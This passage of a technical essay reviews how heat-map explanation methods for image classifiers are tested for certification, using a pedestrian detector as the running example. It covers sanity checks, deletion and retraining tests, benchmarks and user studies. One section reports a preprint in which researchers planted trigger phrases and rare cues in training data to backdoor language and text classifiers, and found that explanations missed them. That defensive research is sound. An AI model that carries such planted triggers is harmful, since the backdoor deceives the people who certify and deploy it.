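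A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to calculate the spurious score, which needs no heat map. For the pedestrian detector, an engineer could add zebra crossings to 200 crops of empty road. If the detector now reports a pedestrian in 30 of them, the score is 0.15. Missing a pedestrian is the more dangerous error, so the engineer should also remove the crossing from photographs of people and count how many people the detector then misses.

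### Cues that leave no visible mark

Heat maps can separate a cue from the object only if the two are in different places. Scanner type can affect the contrast and noise of an entire X-ray, so there may be no region to highlight. Covering one patch of a blurred photograph leaves the rest blurred, and an occlusion map will hardly change. Attaoui and colleagues give this as the likely reason heat maps did poorly in their comparison. Two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, can end up in different clusters even though blur caused both failures.

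A cue on the object itself is just as hard to see in a heat map. The underpass network classified one dog walker as a cyclist with 99.6% confidence. Borg and colleagues suspect that the person's position caused the error, because most dog walkers in the training images were on the pavement and not in the bicycle lane. The heat map highlighted the right area, around the dog, but did not show that position may have affected the classification.

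Suppose most of the pedestrian detector's training photographs were taken in winter, and the detector has learned to look for dark coats. Every hot position is on the person, so the interpretation precision is 1. The engineer can discover the fault only by testing the effect of clothing colour, for example by recolouring the coats or comparing the miss rates for people in dark and light clothing.

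## Testing whether a heat map reflects the network

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a pedestrian without a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with heat maps for an ImageNet classifier and found some of them strikingly similar. An edge detector's output would also score well in a regression test that measures how much of the highlighting lies inside the person's outline. The applicant therefore has to show that a heat map depends on the network before anyone interprets what it highlights.

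### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues reason that a map should change when the network loses what it has learned. An assessor can apply their test to the pedestrian detector as follows:

1. Make a heat map of the pedestrian score for one crop.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again, with the same crop and settings.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
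4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested smaller networks for digits and clothing.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Clear change | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
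| Integrated gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs |

The mixed result in the last row comes from multiplying the gradients by the pixel values. If three pixels have brightness 0, 0.9 and 0, random gradients of 5, −2 and 3 give products of 0, −1.8 and 0, and random gradients of −1, 4 and 2 give 0, 3.6 and 0. Both maps highlight the bright pixel, although the gradients are unrelated. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the structure of the image into the map whatever the weights are. An assessor should therefore compare signed values, because magnitudes alone would hide the change in sign. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add that conclusions about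 images do not transfer directly to text, so a driving model that also reads instructions needs its own test.

In a second test, the engineer shuffles the labels of the training photographs and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new photographs. If its maps match those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot show how people relate to the label "pedestrian". Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that also locate objects, as many pedestrian detectors do.

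In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) examined methods that alter the backward pass, including several LRP rules, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. For every method except DeepLIFT, the maps hardly depended on the weights of the later layers, where much of the separation between classes happens.

The reason is easiest to see for an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. The "pedestrian" map starts with all its relevance in the left unit, and the "cyclist" map with all of it in the right unit. After one layer, the left and right shares are 0.67 and 0.33 for "pedestrian", and the reverse for "cyclist". After five layers, they are 0.502 and 0.498 for "pedestrian", and the reverse for "cyclist". The two maps are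 almost the same because each layer reduces the difference between them to a third of its previous size. The epsilon rule keeps negative contributions, so this argument does not apply to it.

### What a failure means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map of the digit could be correct both for a random network that responds to any pen stroke and for a trained network that recognises the digit. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same effect. When Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks to avoid this problem, guided backpropagation also passed.

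This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not help the applicant much, because crops for the pedestrian detector also tend to show one centred object. If the trained network and a random one give the same map for these crops, the map cannot show that the detector has learned to respond to people, whether the method or the choice of crops causes the match.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the test as a ranking. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which scores poorly in it, but their objections apply more widely. One concerns structural similarity, a common measure for comparing two maps *A* and *B*. It contains the factor

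(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, identical maps give 1. Maps with a covariance of 0.5 give 0.50, and unrelated noise gives 0.005. Since low similarity counts as success, a method that draws random noise would come out best. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

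The other objection is that a randomised network still does some of what it did before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, changing the upper layers cannot make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left many class scores closely related to their old values.

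These points explain why some similarity should remain after randomisation. They do not justify the positive-only rule in the example above, which gives two classes almost the same map in the same network, without any randomisation.

Later work has tried to repair the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposed two new versions. The smooth version averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The efficient version avoids the similarity measure by randomising the whole network and measuring how much more complex the map becomes. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops both versions and identifies the order in which engineers randomise the layers as another weakness of the original test. That order and the similarity measure both belong in the applicant's record. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a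 transformer and found that the maps looked more similar by one type of correlation than by another.

Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map. To judge this, the assessor needs a reference value, which the applicant could get by training the detector twice from different starting weights and comparing the two sets of maps. If their average rank correlation is 0.80, and the correlation between maps from the trained and randomised detectors is 0.78, the maps carry almost no information about training. If the second correlation were 0.20, the maps would pass, but 0.10 would not necessarily be better.

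### Asking about another class

A map can depend on the weights and still be nearly the same for every class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested for this by making one map for the network's most likely class and another for its second most likely. They selected the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and counted how many appeared in both selections. For a 224 × 224 pixel crop, 5% is about 2,509 pixels, so if the selections share 1,700, the overlap is about 68%. Two random selections would overlap by about 5%.

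They drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network and kept those it classified correctly. The table shows whether the median overlap was significantly below 50%, a lenient standard. CASE, their own method, takes the gradient for the chosen class and subtracts the part it shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with that class.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
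| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but gave class-specific maps in only one of these five settings. Four methods also gave opposite results on the same network, DenseNet, depending on the layer. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse activity in the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active per class on average. But in the standard DenseNet-201, that convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels the classifier receives. A map from this layer may be class-specific because it leaves out most of what the classifier uses.

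Overlap is not always a fault. If the two most likely classes are two breeds of terrier, the network may use the same head to recognise both. Legs are likewise evidence for both "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The test matters most when an applicant uses a map to explain why the detector chose one class over another. The engineer can also test the method itself by generating a map for an unrelated class, such as "lorry", on a crop that shows only a person. If that map also highlights the legs, the first map was not specific to "pedestrian".

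Like probability maps, CASE maps leave out legs that support "pedestrian" and "cyclist" equally. They can therefore help explain a mix-up between the two classes, but they cannot support the claim that the person contributes more than the background.

### Removing pixels

A deletion test uses the trained network throughout. The engineer removes the pixels with the highest values in the map, a few at a time, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability should fall early. For example, two maps of the same crop might give these curves:

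| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

A smaller area is better, so map A does better. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The probability should rise early, so a larger area is better.

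Elisha and colleagues point out that neither curve shows whether a map separates one class from a similar one, and they propose a contrastive score to measure this. To test a map meant to explain why the detector chose "cyclist" over "pedestrian", the engineer removes the highlighted pixels and tracks the pedestrian probability minus the cyclist probability. Removing a wheel might raise this difference from −0.8 to +0.4, while removing the legs might lower both probabilities and leave the difference almost the same.

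Deletion and randomisation tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does much worse than those two methods under randomisation. Its deletion result does not prove that its maps are faithful, because a partial copy of the photograph also highlights the object's edges, and blurring these will harm most classifiers' performance. The assessor should also ask for the deletion curve of an edge detector, which any useful method ought to beat.

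The differences between methods can also be very small. Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the drop in confidence. On ResNet, the average drop for all six methods was between 0.134 and 0.141, with standard deviations of about 0.25. The test therefore gave little reason to prefer any of them, even though only two had passed the overlap test on that network. On VGG, the averages ranged from 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ to 0.154 for LayerCAM. (The text of the paper says that Grad-CAM++ produced a larger drop than CASE on VGG, but its table shows a smaller one.)

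The most serious objection to deletion is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A crop full of black holes may confuse the detector wherever the holes are, just as scattered dots confused the network in the retina trial. Binder and colleagues prefer blurred patches because blurring preserves the colours, but they acknowledge that the images are still partly implausible and that different alterations give different results. As a control, the engineer can remove a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the crop. If removing the legs lowers the probability by 0.5 and removing an equal area of road lowers it by 0.4, most of the effect may come from the hole itself rather than the loss of the legs.

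### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), makes a map for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels removed, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information.

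"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested heat maps by removing the pixels they ranked as most important, retraining the network and measuring how far its accuracy fell. Several common methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, identified important pixels no better than random choice. Only certain methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of the image did better, such as a version of SmoothGrad that squares the values before averaging. Retraining also made a surprising difference, since a network retrained with 90% of the pixels removed at random still classified more than 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

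For certification, ROAR has the drawback of testing a different network from the one under assessment. Suppose the detector relies on people, the maps correctly highlight them, and ROAR removes them from the training images. If most of these photographs also contain a zebra crossing, the new network can learn to use the crossing and remain accurate. ROAR would then give the maps a poor score even though they were right about the original detector. The new network can also use the holes themselves, since a person-shaped hole is a good sign of a pedestrian. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps passed both ROAR and the randomisation test, but both tests alter the network that the maps are meant to explain.

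ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Comparing three methods at five levels of removal, with five repeats each, takes 75 training runs. It is better suited to choosing a method during development than to checking a finished detector.

### Shifting what PilotNet relied on

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues at NVIDIA studied PilotNet, which computes a steering command from a camera image. To make a heat map, they averaged the activations in each convolutional layer. Starting with the top layer, they enlarged the averaged grid to match the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result until the map was the size of the image. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. To test the maps, they moved pixels instead of removing them, which avoided leaving holes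 in the image.

To test the maps, they divided each image into a salient part and the rest. The salient part contained all pixels above a saliency threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin because units in higher layers depend on larger areas. They then shifted one part sideways, kept the other in place and recorded the steering command. Shifting the salient part changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the rest had a much smaller effect.

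Shifting pixels in the image provides persuasive evidence because the test uses the trained network and predicts a measurable change in the car's behaviour. If the lane markings move left, the car should steer left. The shifted pixels keep their natural colours and textures, although there are seams where they meet the rest of the image.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than that the map explains the steering. The team chose the margin's width by trial, and a wide margin makes the salient region more likely to include whatever affects the steering. Shifting a region of the same size chosen by an edge detector would show how much the map itself contributes. The map also uses only activations, so it would be the same for any output computed from them. It can show which areas the network responds to, but not which of them made the car turn left.

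For the pedestrian detector, an engineer could move the person sideways within the crop while keeping the background fixed, then move the background while keeping the person fixed. A good detector should find the person in both cases, so a sharp fall in the score when only the background moves would suggest that the detector relies on a spurious cue.

### Images with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary photograph, so none of these tests compares a map with the correct one. Researchers have therefore built tasks in which only one part of the image can determine the answer.

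Yona and Greenfeld joined two small ImageNet photographs into one image. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a group that included baboons. The correct label was always the class from the first group, so a network that had learned the task should rely on the espresso and not the baboon. Their network reached an accuracy of about 77%. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the relevant half for this network, but both halves for a random network. They obtained similar results with handwritten digits beside simple shapes, using one network trained to classify the digit and another to classify the shape.

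These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, at least when the relevant and irrelevant objects are in different places. But the results are a few examples judged by eye, and the task is easier than separating a person's legs from the kerb beside them.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, by Arras, Osman and Samek, scores heat maps using questions such as "What colour is the small cube?" about scenes of simple objects. The scenes are computer-generated, so the exact pixels of the cube are known. One score is the share of the heat map's total that lies on these pixels. Another takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and gives the fraction that are on the object. If the cube covers 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels are on it, this score is 0.75.

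Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and some of their conclusions contradict earlier comparisons. Their scores depend on the assumption that an accurate network must be using the right object. This assumption is more plausible for generated scenes than for street photographs, because the generator can prevent the rest of the scene from revealing the answer. But a network could still use the cube's shadow, and a map that correctly highlighted the shadow would lose points.

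*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this assumption by measuring what the network does. Its artificial birds have exchangeable parts, such as beaks, wings and feet. To measure the beak's importance, the program draws the same bird without a beak and records the change in the class score. It then compares these changes with the importance the explanation assigns to each part. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble images the network was trained on. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and found different strengths and weaknesses.

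Suppose removing the beak, wings and feet lowers a network's score by 4, 2 and 0 respectively. A map that gives these parts values of 5, 3 and 1 ranks them correctly, while one that gives them 1, 3 and 5 ranks them in reverse.

A heat map method's good score on artificial birds does not show that it works for the pedestrian detector. For a closer test, an applicant could use a driving simulator to generate the same street with and without the person, the crossing or the parked car. The engineer would first check that the actual detector performs about as well on these images as on photographs, then compare the changes in the detector's output with the heat maps.

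### What mathematics rules out

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what an attribution can guarantee about a network's behaviour. They considered methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change from the baseline output, as they do for integrated gradients and SHAP. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

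Two functions of one input show the problem. Let *a*(*x*) = *x*. Let *b*(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and 2 − *x* after that, so that *b* rises to 1.5 and then falls. Both functions are 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. With a baseline of zero, any complete method must therefore give the input an attribution of 1 for both functions at *x* = 1. But if *x* rises from 1 to 1.1, *a* rises to 1.1 and *b* falls to 0.9. An engineer cannot tell from the attribution whether the output will rise or fall.

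The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. It requires that the possible networks vary enough for the behaviour near an input to change while the attributions stay the same, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Suppose an engineer uses the attributions to decide whether making a coat slightly brighter would raise the pedestrian score. No decision rule can guarantee that the engineer will predict a rise more often when the score would rise than when it would not. In the worst case, the engineer does no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues obtain similar results for identifying spurious features and for finding changes to an input that would produce a better outcome.

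This rules out arguing that brighter legs would raise the score because integrated gradients is complete and the legs have a positive attribution. Attributions may still be informative for some real networks, because training may produce much better-behaved functions than *b*. The result also does not cover the gradient, ordinary occlusion or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, but that does not make them reliable.

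The theorem does not rule out the simple alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the question precisely and run the network repeatedly. To find out whether brighter coats raise the score, the engineer can brighten the coats in 200 crops and count how often the score goes up. Attributions can still support the applicant's claim that a person's pixels "contribute more" than the background if the claim refers only to shares of a score relative to a stated baseline. That claim does not imply that the detector would find the same person against another background.

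### How much small changes matter

Even a map that reflects the network may change a great deal when the photograph hardly changes. For example, max-pooling over two activations of 1.00 and 0.99 gives an output of 1.00 and a gradient of (1, 0). If the second activation rises to 1.01, the output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the highlighting moves entirely from the first activation to the second. In a large network, thousands of such switches can occur at once.

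One measure of this instability, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map that the engineer finds after adding small amounts of noise to the input. A related measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used both measures. When they replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smoother functions, the explanations became more reliable as measured by infidelity. In the example, a smooth version of the maximum changes the gradient only from about (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502). However, a detector with smooth functions is a different network, so an applicant who wants this benefit has to build and test the detector that way from the start and cannot swap the functions only to make the heat maps.

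Preprocessing can also change a map without changing the network's decision. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to compensate. For example, *f*(*x*) = 2*x* gives 2 at *x* = 1. If engineers add 1 to the input and use 2*x* − 2 instead, the output and the gradient are both still 2, but the gradient multiplied by the input rises from 2 to 4. Integrated gradients also rises from 2 to 4 if the baseline stays at zero, but remains 2 if engineers add 1 to the baseline too.

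A heat map's stability is useful only if the map also depends on the network. An edge detector, which ignores the network, gives nearly the same picture when slight noise is added to the photograph, and guided backpropagation can be stable because it partly copies the photograph. If a small change to the photograph makes the network miss a pedestrian, a faithful map may have to change considerably. The applicant should therefore report the change in the class score alongside the change in the map. Someone who controls a network can alter its heat maps without changing its decisions, so assessors should compute the maps themselves.

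### A separate certificate for explanations

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August 2026 preprint by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, proposes that certification should cover explanations as well as predictions. It begins with two models that behave identically in every test. Suppose one computes the score 2*x* and the other computes 2*x* + 8*v*, where *v* is 1 if a particular sticker is visible and 0 otherwise. If no test image contains the sticker, the two models give the same outputs, so no measure based on those outputs, such as accuracy or the calibration of confidence, can distinguish them, even though the second model fails once stickers appear on the road.

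The theorem is sound, and it describes the same problem as code without a requirement. In a numerical check with 12 input features, the two models made identical predictions during certification. When the hidden feature later became active, one model was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The difference could be seen beforehand in how strongly each model would respond to the feature. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification against such faults needs evidence about how the model reaches its predictions.

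Heat maps do not necessarily provide this evidence. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives *v* an attribution of zero in every test image, because it does so for any input that equals the baseline. The plain gradient reveals the 8 in this example, but if the detector contains a ReLU unit that stays off until the sticker is clearly visible, the gradient through that unit is also zero. An assessor could examine thousands of correct maps of ordinary crops without learning that the unit exists.

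The preprint's own experiment with a language model shows the same limit. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in 20% of the training texts of one class. The phrase caused the intended error in 99% of attacks, compared with 39% when it had not been planted. Neither the prediction checks nor the explanations, which they computed on texts without the phrase, revealed the problem. They report this as a boundary case.

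Their proposed certificate measures stability by comparing a profile of the importance of all features with a reference profile. The score, *S*, is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two profiles, so identical profiles score 0. The certificate requires *S* to be no more than 0.20. In an experiment with a simple text classifier, the team planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the training messages of one class. Attack success rose from 28% to 88%, and accuracy on matching test messages rose from 73% to 89%, so the model appeared to be improving. The rise in *S* from 0.10 to 0.18 was a useful warning that accuracy did not provide, but *S* was still below the limit, so the compromised model would have received the certificate.

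When the team compressed a text classifier by removing 70% of its smallest weights, *S* reached 0.26, above the limit of 0.20. Coverage, how often a set of predicted labels includes the correct one, was still acceptable at 88%. A similar comparison could show car makers whether a pedestrian detector relies on different features after its conversion for the car's computer. However, the evidence so far comes mainly from text and tables, and the limit would need separate justification for images.

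*S* also depends on the reference. If the original detector wrongly relied on zebra crossings and the converted one does so to the same extent, *S* is 0, and the certificate would confirm only that the explanation had not changed.

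## Measuring what assessors learn from the pictures

An assessor can misinterpret an accurate heat map or learn nothing from it. Suppose a map correctly assigns 60% of a pedestrian score to the legs. One assessor may conclude, without justification, that the detector finds anyone whose legs are visible, while another may draw no conclusion. Researchers test what people learn from such pictures by giving them a task with a known answer and comparing how people perform with and without the pictures.

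Most participants in the experiments below were online workers, and the rest included machine-learning researchers and doctors. Certification staff may read the same pictures differently, so it matters how closely each task resembles certification work.

### Predicting the network's answers

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answer for a new image. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this ability in 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images. These came without maps because a map can give away the answer without explaining it.

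One comparison group studied the images and answers without maps. Another got maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas and ignores the network. There were about 30 people in each group and three different tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal.
- **Leaves:** the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves cannot be told apart by shape.
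- **Foxes:** an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong about half of the images, so recognizing the animals did not help participants predict its answers.

The usefulness score is the accuracy of participants who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of those who trained without them. In the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers in the three rounds. The group without maps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34. A star in the table marks a statistically significant gain over the group without maps.

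| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies, perhaps because even a coarse map can separate an animal from the snow around it. The plain gradient was one of the least useful methods for huskies but one of the best for leaves, which differ in fine details such as veins. So an applicant cannot assume that a method that helped people with one task will help with another.

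No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of this failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map can show that the network relied on a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, colour or size mattered. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. Deletion scores did not explain the failure. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. The complexity of the maps was not a good explanation either.

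The pedestrian detector could have the same problem. If the maps highlight the legs of both the people it detects and the people it misses, the assessor still does not know what distinguishes the two groups.

Like assessors, people in this task had to apply what they had learned from a few examples to new images. But they saw only 15 examples, chose between two classes and received $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. Even with the best maps in the husky task, they were wrong about roughly one answer in six by the end. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues that found a similar limit. LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of little help in predicting its answers to new images.

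### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An assessor who reviews individual crops has to notice when the detector is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people do this, in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a network's prediction with an explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names and used many photographs of birds, so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than on what they already knew.

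They tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small image regions, so its heat map is part of its calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches stored from training photographs.

| Explanation | Images | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
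| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

The difference in the last column matters most to an assessor. Someone who accepts every prediction accepts 100% of the correct ones but catches no errors, so their difference is 0.

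Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, including wrong ones. Participants did trust the predictions, but the study does not show that the explanations were the cause, because it had no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, since the class names were hidden.

In a second task, people saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps were less helpful when the network was wrong, and its mistakes are what an assessor most needs to find.

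*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, on which opinions differ widely. It also objects that the study hid the activation values and sorted the stored patches by class, which is not how many part-prototype networks reach their decisions. These objections are good reasons to be cautious about the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but they are less relevant to the Grad-CAM results.

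Participants' own opinions were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they had seen their scores. For a high-risk use such as automated driving, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 10.9% more accurate. An applicant who only asks assessors whether the heat maps helped may therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

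### Heat maps compared with similar examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with a much simpler explanation consisting of the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the new image. For a crop that the detector calls "pedestrian", these would be the three most similar training photographs labelled "pedestrian".

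In the main study, 320 lay participants saw an image, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a heat map or the three similar images. Extremal perturbation, one of the heat-map methods, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence as high as possible. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier.

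| Shown in addition to the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM heat maps. Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the map that ignored the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bee-eater that the network called a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown as similar images had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. A heat map would often highlight the bird whether the label was right or wrong.

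Similar images and extremal perturbation both reduced accuracy on dog breeds. The network often confused breeds that look almost the same, and three photographs of the wrong breed then seemed to confirm its answer. Similar images could likewise mislead an assessor if the detector mistakes a shop-window mannequin for a person.

These figures come from a set with twice as many wrong labels as right ones. The researchers produced half of the wrong ones by slightly altering photographs to deceive the network. They also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels by the network's confidence alone was right 80.8% of the time. People shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heat maps up to 88.8%. The map that ignored the classifier also helped, so part of the benefit may come simply from drawing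 attention to the main object. On dog breeds, the confidence threshold was right 81.1% of the time. People shown heat maps did worse than that, while people shown similar images were right 82.9% of the time.

The share of wrong labels can change which explanation appears to help. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations generally accepted more labels, except when the map did not depend on the classifier. Suppose a cautious reader accepts 90% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones, while a trusting reader accepts 95% and 65%. If 80% of the labels are right, the cautious reader is correct 82% of the time and the trusting reader 83%. If only a third are right, their scores are 63% and 55%. The trusting reader scores slightly higher when most labels are right but accepts more of the wrong ones, so an applicant should report the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels separately.

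In a smaller study, 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision did the ImageNet task. The six who were given similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who were given Grad-CAM maps. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that expertise made Grad-CAM more useful.

### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

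All these tasks concern single answers. In certification, the assessor must judge the whole network without knowing in advance what might be wrong with it. The 2022 study in which Adebayo and colleagues planted tags, stripes and blur in training images comes closest to this situation because it included an experiment on approval.

Of the 200 participants, 30 were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 knew the field well, and 99 had little or no familiarity with it. They assessed networks that classify dog breeds. Some of the networks were sound, and others relied on a planted cue. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The experimenters randomly chose which participants to tell in advance about possible spurious cues.

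The three kinds of explanation were SmoothGrad, the averaged gradient map; TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a named concept; and a list of the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control condition showed only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Faulty network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, warned |
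| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

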